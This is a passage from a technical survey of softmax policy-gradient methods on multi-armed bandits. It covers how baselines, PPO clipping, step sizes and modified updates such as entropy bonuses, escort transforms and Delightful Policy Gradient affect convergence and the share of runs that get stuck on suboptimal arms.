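The baseline works by changing how far the common updates move the policy, not by making updates less noisy. The variance of the natural gradient is unbounded near a corner with or without the baseline, because the rule still divides by tiny probabilities. This supports the argument of Chung and colleagues. It also fits the trade-off theorem, since the baseline makes convergence certain but the proven rate falls from exponential to 1/t.

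The proof allows noisy rewards as long as they are bounded, but it assumes exact knowledge of average rewards that a real agent would have to estimate. The baseline is the exact average reward of the current policy, and the step size at each draw depends on the true average reward of the arm drawn. The paper leaves the effect of estimated baselines open.

Convergence can also remain very slow, even when a baseline lets the policy escape an arm it might otherwise have stayed on for good. In a simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second about 0.95, but individual rewards from the best arm jumped between −2.03 and 3.97. The policy initially chose the second arm with 88 percent probability. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it moved to the best arm.

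### Do TRPO and PPO fail for this reason?

Mei and colleagues propose that their theorem explains the seed sensitivity of deep reinforcement learning. They argue that because TRPO and PPO derive from the natural gradient, they cannot be fast without some chance of failure, and that the need to try several seeds is "an unavoidable consequence". The theorem does not establish this, because in practice these algorithms use batches, learned baselines and, in PPO's case, clipping, which the algorithm in the proof does not.

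Learned baselines affect the theorem, although constant batches do not. The natural gradient's failure depends on an infinite committal rate, which a perfect value baseline removes. An estimated baseline might remove it only partly, especially early in training when the estimate is poor. It is therefore an open question whether TRPO and PPO keep a committal rate above 1 in practice, and Mei and colleagues list updates of this kind among the techniques that still need analysis with sampled gradients.

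Clipping gives little protection against commitment and may encourage it. PPO's usual clip removes the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than 20 percent in one round of updates, so an action at 0.1 percent can rise only to about 0.12 percent, while one at 60 percent can rise to 72 percent. Once an action's probability exceeds about 83 percent, a 20 percent increase would take it past 100 percent, so the clip no longer limits its growth.

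Wang, He and colleagues (2019) analysed this asymmetry in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, before the committal rate was introduced. They studied a simplified PPO that draws one action at a time and moves its probability to the clipping limit, up if the reward is positive and down if it is negative. In their example, three arms give rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and start with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. One update lowers the best arm's probability to 17.6 percent on average, whereas the natural gradient's average update is in the right direction and only its unlucky runs go wrong.

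About 30 percent of their trials ended in a local optimum, on this bandit and on one with continuous actions and random starts. Their simplified algorithm has no baseline and commits more abruptly than ordinary PPO. They propose widening the clipping range for rare actions while keeping the whole policy within a limit like TRPO's.

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested a standard PPO on a bandit with up to 100 actions. One action gave an average reward of 1. Of the others, about half gave no reward and half gave about 0.5. Failures became more common as the number of actions grew, and with 100 actions PPO got stuck on the mediocre ones in about half of the runs. If a batch happens to contain only bad and mediocre actions, PPO raises the probabilities of the mediocre ones as far as the clip allows, which makes the best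 action less likely to appear in the next batch.

Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 still left 15 percent of runs stuck. Larger batches helped only partly. A batch big enough to include every action solves the bandit, but in a problem with many states, the agent would need such a batch in each state.

Another version of PPO replaces the clip with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. Hsu and colleagues found that it succeeded in all 20 runs with 100 actions. This fits poorly with Mei and colleagues' explanation, because the penalised version is closer to the natural gradient than the clipped version is. For a softmax policy with exact gradients, the natural gradient is the same as mirror descent, which the penalty approximates. If PPO failed mainly because it derives from the natural gradient, the penalised version should have failed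 at least as often.

The comparison suggests that clipping is the larger problem on this bandit, although twenty successes do not rule out an occasional failure, and the stuck runs might have escaped with longer training.

The best-known seed experiments differ from the theorem's setting in another respect. The TRPO agents that Henderson and colleagues trained on simulated robots had continuous actions and no softmax. Agents trained without any policy gradient also vary between seeds, so the theorem can't be a general explanation of why seeds matter. Early commitment is still a credible cause of some failures in tasks with discrete actions, and PPO fails this way in the bandit experiments.

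### Running the algorithm many times

If failure is a matter of luck, one can simply try again. Mei and colleagues proved that the best of O(log(1/δ)) independent runs of the natural gradient converges to the best policy at an exponential rate with probability at least 1 − δ. If a single run succeeds with probability s, all n runs fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the number of runs needed is

n = log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − s)).

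If half of all runs succeed, the chance that every run fails is below 1 percent with seven runs and about one in a million with 20. A fast algorithm that sometimes fails can therefore be a better choice than a slow one that never fails, particularly when the runs can be done in parallel.

The number of runs needed depends far more on s than on δ. If only one run in a hundred succeeds, it takes 459 runs to bring the chance that they all fail down to the same 1 percent. The proof's lower bound on s counts only runs that draw the best arm every time. For a uniform start over K arms, that bound is at most e^(−e(K − 1)), where e is about 2.718. Using this bound with δ = 0.01 requires at least 68 runs for two arms and about 190 billion for ten. Most successful runs draw some other arms too, so the true number should be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't bound it.

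Repeating a run with new seeds helps less when the starting policy is bad, because every run begins from the same logits and a new seed changes only the order of the draws. The guaranteed lower bound on s shrinks exponentially with the odds against the best arm. If that arm starts with a probability of 1 percent, most runs will commit to another arm before drawing it once.

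## How the step size decides the share of failed runs, 2023 to 2026

The natural gradient can lock in, but the ordinary softmax gradient reaches the best arm with probability one if no two arms have the same average reward, even when it learns from its own draws and noisy rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023) proved this for small constant step sizes, and *Small steps no more* (2024) extended the result to every constant step size. The step size still strongly affects how many runs fail within a given training time.

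### Why the noise fades near a corner

With a constant step size, noise usually keeps a gradient method from converging. As the gradient shrinks, each update makes less progress, and noise of a fixed size eventually outweighs that progress. The standard remedy is to shrink the steps over time. Earlier convergence proofs for softmax policies relied on this, often with extra penalties, and most guaranteed only that the shortfall falls like 1/√t or more slowly.

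In a softmax bandit, the noise fades without any such help. Take two arms, and let p be the probability of the better one. Drawing the better arm changes its logit by η(1 − p)R, and drawing the other arm changes it by −ηpR. If every reward is +1 or −1, then R² is always 1, and the average squared change is

η²[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = η²p(1 − p).

The average change is ηp(1 − p)Δ. The noise and the average change both contain the factor p(1 − p), so they shrink together and their ratio is the same for every policy. Near a corner, the policy almost always draws the dominant arm, which barely changes the logits, and rarely makes the draws that would change them a lot.

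*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves a similar result for any number of arms and combines it with the fact that the reward surface curves less where the gradient is small. The harm from noise therefore shrinks as fast as the progress does, so a small constant step size is enough.

### Why no arm can keep all the draws

That argument fails for large steps, which can lower the expected reward even on average. *Small steps no more* therefore looks at how often the policy draws each arm. If the policy draws an arm only finitely often, the probabilities it gives that arm over time add up to a finite number. The arm's logit can then move only a finite distance in total, because each of the finitely many draws of that arm moves the logit by a limited amount, and every other draw moves it in proportion to the arm's probability.

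Suppose that from some point on the policy draws only one arm. The logits of all the other arms then stay bounded. The drawn arm's logit moves in proportion to the probability left for the others, whose sum over all steps is also finite, so it stays bounded too. But if every logit is bounded, every arm's probability stays above some positive minimum, and the policy must draw every arm infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption, so the policy draws at least two arms infinitely often.

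This agrees with the ordinary gradient's committal rate of 1. With two arms, the rest of the proof is short, because the better arm's logit rises on average whatever the current policy is. More arms require a longer argument. Mei and colleagues do not prove convergence for tied arms, though they expect it.

### What convergence leaves open

The theorem covers very large step sizes, and *Small steps no more* cites earlier experiments in which softmax policies still learned with a step size of 2¹⁴, or 16,384. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) showed that eventual convergence guarantees little over a limited training time. In one of its examples, the better arm pays +1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, while the other arm always pays 0. If the policy starts with even probabilities, the first draw of the better arm has a one-in-four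 chance of paying −1, which divides that arm's odds by e^η, or about two million at a step size of 14.5. The policy then has a better than even chance of not drawing the better arm in the next million steps, although it is certain to draw that arm eventually.

They also describe a simple algorithm that converges but performs badly. At step t it tries a random arm with probability 1/(t log t), and otherwise takes the arm with the best average so far. It explores infinitely often, so it eventually finds the best arm. But the chance that it has not yet explored at all only halves between the thousandth step and the millionth. An unlucky first draw can leave it on the wrong arm for that whole time, and its average regret grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

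*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* included a bound on regret, but Baudry and colleagues found a gap in its proof. The proof treats the best arm's lowest probability during a run as independent of the policy's shortfall at a given step. The two are related, because runs with a large shortfall are likely to be those in which the best arm's probability became low. The corrected bound contains the average of 1/π(best)² over runs, which a few extreme runs can dominate. If the best arm's probability fell to 1/T in one run out of T, this average would be about T, and the bound would no longer be logarithmic. Baudry and colleagues could fully repair the proof only for two arms.

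### Splitting the regret in two

Their own analysis begins with a line of algebra. With two arms, regret is Δ times the sum of 1 − p over all steps, averaged over runs. They write

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

When p is 0.99, the left side is 0.01, and almost all of it comes from p(1 − p). When p is 0.01, the left side is 0.99, and 0.98 of that comes from (1 − p)². The term p(1 − p) therefore mostly measures the occasional mistakes of a policy that has learned, while (1 − p)² measures the time when the policy rarely picks the best arm. Baudry and colleagues call the regret from (1 − p)² the failure regret.

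The other part of the regret grows at most logarithmically for every step size. The better arm's logit rises by ηΔp(1 − p) on average at each step. If the logit starts at zero, its average final value divided by η equals Δ times the expected sum of p(1 − p), which is this part of the regret. The odds of the better arm, p/(1 − p), grow on average by at most a constant per step, so after T steps their average is at most proportional to T. With two arms, the logit is half the logarithm of these odds, so this part of the regret is at most roughly log(T)/(2η). Whether total regret is logarithmic therefore depends only on the failure regret.

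### Why the threshold lies near the gap

To bound the failure regret, Baudry and colleagues follow the inverse odds, x = (1 − p)/p, which become very large when the best arm is rare. The gap between the arms raises the better arm's logit on average, which lowers x. Noise has the opposite effect. It moves the logit up and down equally, but x depends exponentially on the logit, so a fall in the logit raises x by more than an equal rise lowers it. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a small step size, the average change in x per step is at most about

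−2η(Δ − η)(1 − p)².

If η is below Δ, the inverse odds fall on average at every step. They start at 1 when the starting probabilities are equal, and they cannot go below zero. The sum of (1 − p)² is therefore at most about 1/(2η(Δ − η)) on average, however long training lasts. For a gap of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 20,000 steps, the exact version of the bound limits total regret to about 81, while choosing arms at random would give a regret of 1,000. At this gap, the guarantee also allows step sizes about a thousand times larger than the 2023 bound allowed.

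Above the threshold, some bandits produce too many failures. In the example Baudry and colleagues use, the better arm pays +1 or −1 with average Δ, and the other always pays 0. Only draws of the better arm change the policy. Suppose a run of n such draws is unlucky, with an average of −Δ instead of +Δ. While the better arm is rare, this lowers the difference between the two logits by about 2ηΔn. To push the arm's probability down to about 1/T, the unlucky stretch must last for about

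n = log(T)/(2ηΔ)

draws. For a small gap, the probability of such a stretch is about exp(−2Δ²n), and substituting for n gives

exp(−Δ·log(T)/η) = T^(−Δ/η).

A run that fails in this way is likely to spend the rest of its T steps on the worse arm, which adds about ΔT to its regret. Failed runs therefore add about T^(1 − Δ/η) to the average regret, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If η is larger than Δ, this contribution grows as a power of T. If η is smaller than Δ, it shrinks as T grows, because failures become rare faster than the regret from each one rises.

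A larger step size makes more runs fail because it takes fewer unlucky draws for a run to get stuck. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and 20,000 steps, the formula gives about 990 unlucky draws at η = 0.05 and 99 at η = 0.5. What happens when η is very close to Δ is still an open theoretical question.

The policy's probabilities show the same threshold. In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (July 2026), Jia and Ouyang calculate how p moves on average in continuous time. When both arms have reward noise with variance 1, the direction depends on the sign of

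Δ + η(1 − 2p).

If η is below Δ, the better arm gains probability on average for every p. At η = 2Δ it does so only while p is below 75 percent, and at η = 5Δ only while p is below 60 percent. Above these levels, the average update makes the policy worse. The policy still converges because noise carries it away from the balance point, but this can take much longer.

The threshold equals Δ only for rewards of a particular size. Baudry and colleagues show that smaller or rarer rewards allow larger steps. If two advertisements have click rates of 2 and 1 percent, and each click gives a reward of 1, the general condition limits the step size to about 0.01. Accounting for how rare clicks are raises the limit to about 0.38.

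A baseline can have a similar effect by shrinking the rewards used in the updates. A discrete-time theorem by Jia and Ouyang covers any baseline that doesn't depend on the current draw and keeps the resulting rewards within a set limit. For two arms with constant rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, its condition permits a step size of about 0.046 without a baseline and 8.5 with a baseline of 0.95, though choosing this baseline also requires knowing the rewards in advance.

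### Ten thousand runs at four step sizes

Baudry and colleagues tested the threshold on two arms whose rewards were always +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. They trained 10,000 policies at each of four step sizes, starting each policy with equal probabilities for the two arms, and measured the share of runs that did worse than choosing at random. The last two columns of the table compare the fraction of these failures that remained each time the training length doubled with the fraction predicted by the T^(−Δ/η) rule.

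| Step size | Worse than random after 5,000 steps | After 10,000 | After 20,000 | Observed fraction left per doubling | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 = 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 29% | 25% |
| Δ = 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% | 47% | 50% |
| 2Δ = 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 69% | 71% |
| 5Δ = 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 88% | 87% |

The agreement is close, although 0.06 percent is only six runs. The rule predicts how fast failures decline but not how common they are. At η = Δ, for example, T^(−Δ/η) is 0.005 percent after 20,000 steps, a hundredth of the observed share.

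Every one of these failed runs would eventually reach the better arm, so none of them is locked in. But at large step sizes, waiting for that is impractical. If the pattern continued, reducing the share of failed runs at 5Δ from 15.5 to 1 percent would take about 900,000 times as many steps. At 2Δ, reducing it from 3.6 to 1 percent would take about 13 times as many.

A larger step size improves the runs that succeed. After 20,000 steps, the logarithmic part of the regret is at most about 60 with a step size of Δ/2 and about 8 with 5Δ. But at 5Δ, the failed runs alone add at least 155 to the average regret. A researcher who tuned the step size by looking at a typical run would choose the larger value and could easily overlook the failures.

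Baudry and colleagues connect this trade-off with a theorem by Fan and Glynn that applies to bandit algorithms in general, not only policy gradients. If an algorithm keeps its regret within a factor 1 + b of the theoretical minimum on every bandit, its chance of losing reward in proportion to T shrinks only about as fast as T^(−(1 + b)). An algorithm with average regret closer to the minimum therefore reduces the risk of such large losses more slowly as T grows.

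### More arms require smaller steps

In a second experiment, Baudry and colleagues used ten arms. The best paid +1 or −1 with an average of 0.1, the second always paid 0, and the other eight always paid −1. They again trained 10,000 policies for 20,000 steps at each step size. Only the two smallest step sizes, 0.01 and 0.02, led to logarithmic average regret.

The final regrets formed two peaks, with few runs in between. One peak contained the successful runs and moved towards zero as the step size grew, consistent with the log(T)/η term in the regret. The other contained the failed runs; a run that always takes the second arm has a regret of 2,000 over 20,000 steps. At a step size of 0.5, about 30 percent of runs were in the failure peak, so the average regret falls between the peaks and matches almost no individual run.

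Baudry and colleagues also proved that the step size η must shrink as the number of arms, K, increases. Consider a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 0 and whose other arms always give −Δ. Policy gradient's regret on this bandit is about log(T)/η, however many arms there are. But an algorithm that performs well on every bandit has to test each of the K − 1 worse arms often enough to rule it out. By a classic lower bound from Lai and Robbins, this testing adds at least about (K − 1)·log(T)/2 to the regret when Δ is small. If η is above roughly 2/(K − 1), policy gradient's regret falls below this bound, which means it tests the worse arms too little, and its regret must grow as a power of T on some other bandit.

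Standard bandit algorithms avoid this problem by keeping separate records for each arm and exploring each one separately. In policy gradient, the best arm's logit moves the same way whether it faces one alternative or nine identical ones. Baudry and colleagues conjectured that the true threshold is about 2Δ/K, which is 0.02 in the ten-arm experiment. They proved logarithmic regret for step sizes slightly below this threshold, but only when all suboptimal arms have the same gap.

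### Picking a winner at random

In March 2026, Lattimore showed that unequal gaps can require much smaller steps. His example is a bandit with two good arms, whose average rewards are 1 and 1 − Δ, and many bad arms with an average reward of 0. The policy starts uniform, so it mostly draws bad arms at first, and both good arms have an advantage of nearly 1. Whichever good arm gets ahead by chance then tends to extend its lead, because each logit's update is proportional to its arm's probability.

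The average rate at which the best arm's logit gains on the second arm's is

η[π(second)·Δ + (π(best) − π(second))·R],

where R is the policy's current shortfall. In a two-armed bandit, R equals π(second)·Δ, and the whole expression simplifies to 2ηΔ·π(best)·π(second), which is always positive. With many bad arms, R starts close to 1. If the second arm is ahead by more than a small margin, the expression becomes negative, and the average update widens the wrong arm's lead.

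With exact gradients, a uniform start prevents this self-trapping, but sampling noise can put the second arm ahead. Lattimore shows that, early in training, the effect of the gap and the accumulated noise grow exponentially at the same rate. On a suitably adjusted time scale s, the best arm's lead approximately follows a normal distribution with

mean 2Δ(e^(s/2) − 1) and variance η(e^s − 1).

As s grows, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation approaches 2Δ/√η. If √η is much larger than Δ, the best arm's chance of leading is close to 50 percent. For a gap of 0.002, this approximation gives the best arm a 54 percent chance of leading when η equals the gap, and a 98 percent chance when η equals the square of the gap, 0.000004.

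By the time the policy rarely picks the bad arms, one good arm has nearly all the probability. The policy then behaves as if it were on a two-armed bandit, possibly from a terrible starting point. Lattimore proves that the average regret over n steps is proportional to nΔ if the step size lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by the number of arms. The theorem also requires the number of arms to be at least a constant times log(n/Δ). The bad arms reinforce the leading arm only while they still have some probability, and a larger group of bad arms keeps some probability for longer.

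The proof is for a continuous-time version of the algorithm, which Lattimore believes closely approximates the ordinary one. He also simulated the ordinary algorithm with a gap of 0.002, plotting 40 runs at each of six step sizes, and found the same behaviour. The effect seemed absent with only three arms.

The ten-arm experiment by Baudry and colleagues has the same structure, with two nearly equal arms and eight much worse ones. It can't distinguish between the proposed thresholds because, with a gap of 0.1, Δ² is 0.01 and 2Δ/K is 0.02, and these were the two step sizes that worked.

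### Two theorems that seem to conflict

In July 2026, Jia and Ouyang proved logarithmic regret for step sizes much larger than Δ². In continuous time, with reward noise of variance 1, any step size below 2Δ/K is enough, which is the threshold Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. For the discrete algorithm with rewards and baselines between 0 and 1, a step size of Δ/(2K) is enough. The theorem allows unequal gaps, so it covers Lattimore's bandit. For a small enough gap, there are step sizes at which Jia and Ouyang's theorem guarantees logarithmic regret but Lattimore's gives regret proportional to n.

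The two results are compatible because logarithmic regret describes growth over unlimited time. The bound of Jia and Ouyang has the form

A·log(1 + BT) + D,

where A, B and D do not depend on the training time T. The fixed part D grows exponentially with the number of arms, roughly like (1 + C)^(K − 1), where C is at least twice the largest gap divided by the smallest in the discrete version. Until T is comparable to D, the bound does not exclude regret proportional to T.

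Lattimore's theorem requires the number of arms, K, to grow with the logarithm of the training time, so for a fixed K it proves failure only up to a time that grows exponentially with K. Both theorems allow a bad period of that length, but if K stays fixed and training continues indefinitely, regret eventually grows only logarithmically. Enough bad arms can still make the bad period fill any fixed training time.

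Neither proof shows how long the bad period lasts on a particular bandit. For ten arms, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a step size of Δ/(2K) = 0.005, the fixed part of Jia and Ouyang's bound is about 7 × 10¹⁴, but no policy could lose more than 20,000 in 20,000 steps.

Lattimore's own guarantee is no more informative at this scale. Lattimore's discrete-time analysis, also from March 2026, requires

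η ≤ Δmin²/(120·Δmax·log(nK)),

where Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps and n is the number of steps. In the same example, this is about 0.000007. Even if the unspecified constant in his regret bound were 1, the bound would be over 30 million. For a run of this size, simulations are better evidence than either guarantee. The presence of Δmax in the condition does fit the random-winner mechanism, because much worse arms are what amplifies an early lead. When all the gaps are equal, Δmin²/Δmax is just Δ.

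Lattimore's condition allows steps larger than 1/K when there are many arms and all the gaps are large, although Baudry and colleagues proved that such steps lead to regret that grows as a power of T. Lattimore explains that the two results are compatible because the lower bound applies when training continues without limit at a fixed step size, while his step size depends on a training length chosen in advance.

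### Choosing a step size without knowing the gap

All these thresholds depend on the gap, which the agent does not know. It would have to estimate the gap from its draws, and a policy that has stopped drawing the best arm can't estimate it well. Underestimating the gap is safe but slows learning, while overestimating it can cause failures.

For two arms, Baudry and colleagues suggest a step size that depends only on the planned number of steps:

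η = √(log(T)/T).

For 20,000 steps, this is about 0.022. If the gap is well above this, the regret bound applies. If the gap is smaller, even always choosing the worse arm adds relatively little regret. Regret is therefore provably at most of order √(T·log T), whatever the gap is. At a gap of 0.1, the explicit bound for 20,000 steps is about 146, compared with 81 for a step size set to half the true gap. The difference grows with longer training because the first bound rises roughly like √T and the second like log T. If all suboptimal arms have the same gap, a step size of η = 1/√T gives a similar guarantee for any number of arms.

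When the training length is also unknown, the step size at step t is set to about √(log(t)/t). For two arms, this gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The early steps are large, and with a gap of 0.1, the step size stays above the gap for about the first 650 steps. The guarantee still holds for two arms because later, smaller steps can correct enough of the early damage.

In a bandit like Lattimore's, a decreasing schedule would take its largest steps early, when chance determines which of the two good arms gets ahead. Lattimore suggests starting with tiny steps and increasing them later instead. His proof requires a step size of order Δmin²/Δmax only to keep the best arm from falling behind. Once that arm has a comfortable lead, the rest of the proof only requires η to be at most Δmin/4. It is hard to know when to increase the step size, because the agent can see which arm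 is ahead but can't tell whether it is the best one.

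## Updates designed to escape a bad policy, 1991 to 2026

A smaller step size makes a policy less likely to enter a bad corner, but the update still contains the factor π(a), which makes corners slow to leave. Since 1991, researchers have tried changing the update. Most of their proofs assume exact gradients. An ordinary softmax policy with one logit per action never locks in under that assumption, so these proofs can only show that escape is faster. Some of the changes make lock-in possible when the agent learns from actions it samples itself.

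### Entropy bonuses and the log barrier

Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization Using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added the policy's entropy to the objective to keep REINFORCE from converging too early. The agent maximises r̄ + τH, where H is the entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus. The gradient keeps its usual form, with r(a) − τ log π(a) in place of r(a), so an arm's bonus grows as its probability falls.

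In the earlier example with two arms whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, suppose the policy chooses the better arm with probability 1 percent. An entropy bonus with τ = 0.1 raises that arm's gradient from 0.00099 to 0.0055. But the gradient is still multiplied by π(a), and the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for this as π(a) shrinks. At 0.1 percent, the gradient is only 0.0008 even with the bonus.

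The bonus also changes which policy is best. The new objective is highest when probabilities are proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), which here gives 73 percent to the better arm and 27 percent to the other. With τ = 0.01, the better arm would end at 99.995 percent, but the bonus would add only 46 percent to its gradient at the start, when its probability is 1 percent.

Researchers usually explained the success of entropy bonuses by exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues found that in some environments higher entropy also smoothed the reward surface, which allowed larger learning rates. In 2020 Mei and colleagues proved that entropy helps even with exact gradients, which already include every arm's reward, so this benefit can't come from exploration.

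Their argument depends on how the gradient shrinks with the shortfall δ. Without a bonus, the gradient near the optimum shrinks in proportion to δ, so each update gains an amount proportional to δ², which gives the 1/t rate. With a bonus, δ measures the distance from the best value of the new objective, and the gradient shrinks only in proportion to √δ. Each update therefore removes a roughly fixed share of δ, and the error falls exponentially.

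That share can be tiny. In Mei and colleagues' escort paper, it scales as c², where c is now the lowest probability of any action in any state during training. A policy that starts very close to a corner has a very small c, so the theorem guarantees little about how fast the policy gets out.

Agarwal and colleagues had analysed a stronger penalty in 2019, the log barrier, which adds λ times the average of log π(a) over the arms. Entropy always lies between 0 and log K, so a policy can give up the whole bonus at a limited cost. The log barrier has no lower limit, and it falls towards minus infinity as any arm's probability approaches zero. It adds

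λ(1/K − π(a))

to the gradient for each logit. For a very rare arm this is a push of about λ/K, with no factor of π(a). With λ = 0.01 the better arm's gradient is 0.0059 at 1 percent and still 0.0051 at 0.1 percent. The agent knows its own probabilities, so it can compute this push without ever drawing the arm.

The drawback is again bias. In the example, the better arm's probability stops at 95 percent, and getting it closer to 100 requires a smaller λ, which weakens the push. Agarwal and colleagues proved a convergence rate of 1/√t, which is eventually slower than the ordinary gradient's 1/t.

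### The escort transform

Later in 2020 Mei and colleagues kept the objective and replaced the softmax. Their escort transform sets

π(a) = |θ(a)|^p / Σ |θ(b)|^p,

where p is at least 1. The gradient for θ(a) is then proportional to π(a)^(1 − 1/p) times the advantage, with a sign that depends on θ(a). For an arm at 1 percent, p = 2 changes the damping factor from 0.01 to 0.1, and p = 1 removes it. As p grows, the damping approaches that of the softmax.

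With exact gradients, and with p either equal to 1 or at least 2, they proved that the shortfall on a bandit is at most

9K^(1/p) / (c^(2 − 2/p)·t),

where c is the best arm's lowest probability during training. For ten arms and c = 0.001, this is 90/t at p = 1 and about 28,000/t at p = 2, compared with 5,000,000/t for the softmax. The factor K^(1/p) counts against small values of p, but it outweighs the gain only if c is above 1/√K, when the best arm is never rare anyway. With many states, the bound at p = 1 also has no c in it and grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

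In a test with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the softmax policy drifted towards always choosing the second arm, and its learning plateaued. The escort policies drifted less in that direction, especially those with small p. At p = 1 the learning curve was less smooth because the escort transform has a kink at zero.

The natural gradient did about as well as the escort transform with p = 2. This is because both change each arm's log-probability at a rate equal to the arm's advantage, in continuous time, when the escort transform uses a step size of ‖θ‖²/4. Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector.

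The resemblance is a problem for an agent that learns from draws. Suppose REINFORCE updates an escort policy with p = 2, positive rewards and no baseline. Each draw of one arm multiplies every other arm's parameter by 1 − 2ηR/‖θ‖². During a streak of draws of the same arm, the other arms' probabilities shrink exponentially, so the streak can last forever. For p above 2, their total probability shrinks like t^(−p/(p − 2)), which is a committal rate above 1 for every finite p. The softmax is the limiting case, with a rate of exactly 1, and it avoids an endless streak. Mei and colleagues analysed only exact gradients, where such streaks cannot happen.

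### The alternate estimator

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, kept both the softmax and the objective, and changed only how the agent estimates the gradient from a draw. The ordinary rule scales the drawn arm's change by 1 − π(A) and adjusts all the other logits. Theirs is

θ(A) ← θ(A) + η(R − b),

with every other logit left alone. If b equals the policy's true average reward, both rules have the same average and differ only in their noise. Near a corner, the ordinary rule barely moves when the agent draws the dominant arm. Under the alternate rule, the dominant arm's logit moves up or down by the full amount of the reward noise.

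The dominant logit therefore takes a random walk, which can carry the policy out of the corner. If the logit has to fall by D, this typically takes on the order of (D/(ησ))² draws, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. D is roughly the logarithm of the odds against the rare arm, so the walk takes far fewer draws than a wait proportional to the odds themselves. But because the walk has no drift, it can also take the policy deeper into the corner. After 100(D/(ησ))² draws, the logit would still not have fallen by D in about 8 percent of runs.

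An inaccurate baseline can also help. If b is above every arm's reward, each draw lowers the drawn arm's logit on average, and the dominant arm loses the most because the agent draws it most often. The policy moves towards probabilities proportional to 1/(b − r(a)). For rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of 4, these probabilities are 18, 27 and 55 percent. The bias disappears as the agent learns a better baseline. If b is below every reward, the effect reverses, and every draw of the dominant arm strengthens it by an amount that doesn't fade. While the baseline stays that low, the policy commits exponentially fast, as it does under the natural gradient without a baseline.

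Both effects appeared in the experiments. Garg and colleagues first used three arms with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and a starting policy that chose the best arm about once in 22,000 draws. Over 1,000 steps and 150 runs per setting, the policy learned good behaviour with the alternate estimator but learned nothing with the ordinary estimator or even the exact gradient. When they removed the reward noise, every method failed from this start. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, an initial baseline of +4 greatly helped the alternate estimator, but a baseline of −4 made it worse than the ordinary one, even from a uniform start.

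Agents can also end up committed to bad actions without being started that way. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right actions halfway through training. The agents had learned to expect a return of about −200, so their baseline was then far too high. With the alternate estimator, the policy's entropy jumped and the agents recovered. Agents with the ordinary estimator did not recover when they used the step sizes that had worked best before the swap. The alternate estimator's advantage was smaller on the Acrobot pendulum and in a test with neural networks.

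Garg and colleagues did not test PPO or other methods that learn from batches. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise that drives the random walk, but an optimistic baseline still helps.

### Delightful Policy Gradient

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, keeps the ordinary update but multiplies the contribution of each draw by a weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(−U·log(1/π(A)))),

where U is the advantage of the drawn action and log(1/π(A)) measures how surprising the draw was. Osband calls their product "delight". A rare action that does well gets a weight close to 1, a rare action that does badly gets a weight close to 0, and a common action gets about one half. A temperature setting, normally 1, controls how sharply the weight switches between these values.

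Mei and Osband analysed the rule with exact gradients. For a policy near a bad corner, they divide the arms other than the dominant one into allies, which are better than it, and harmful arms, which are worse. A harmful arm's term lowers its own logit and raises the dominant arm's, which causes self-trapping. An ally's term raises its own logit and lowers the dominant arm's, so even an ally that isn't the best arm helps the best arm catch up with the dominant one.

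The weight removes most of the harm. In the three-arm example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, suppose the policy almost always picks the second arm, and picks the best arm with a probability of 0.4 percent and the worst with 0.1 percent. The best arm's term then has a weight of 0.63, and the worst arm's term has a weight of 0.004.

Mei and Osband also study the zero-temperature limit, where the weight is 1 for a positive advantage and 0 for a negative one. If x is the best arm's probability and z is the worst arm's, this weight changes the condition for the best arm to catch up with the dominant arm from x > 4z to approximately x > 4z². When the worst arm's probability is 1 percent, the best arm's must exceed about 0.04 percent instead of 4 percent.

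The paper describes the remaining bad region as having measure zero, but the set of points with x < 4z² has a small positive area. The convergence proof relies on this claim, so it has a gap for starting points in that region. The theorem is probably still true, because z² falls faster than x there, which should eventually carry the policy out.

Their best-known result is a bound on the escape time with the all-or-nothing weight:

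(4K/(Δ'·ε))·log(π(dominant)/π(best)),

where ε is the total probability of all arms except the dominant one, and Δ' is the difference in reward between the best and dominant arms. The bound applies close to a corner, where the best arm has at least a 1/K share of ε. It covers the time until the best arm draws level or the policy leaves this region, whichever comes first.

The bound still contains a factor of 1/ε, even though its logarithm makes it look exponentially better than the ordinary gradient's waiting time. With two arms, ε is the better arm's probability. If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.9 and the better arm starts at 1 percent, the bound is about 37,000 time units, while the ordinary gradient needs only about 540. Delightful Policy Gradient removes self-trapping, but not the slowness caused by π(a) alone.

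Their simulation shows that the new rule helps when there is a harmful arm. The three arms had rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, and the starting logits put about 98 percent of the probability on the second arm. As Δ shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew faster than 1/Δ with the ordinary gradient and nearly in proportion to 1/Δ with the new rule.

### When the gate creates a trap

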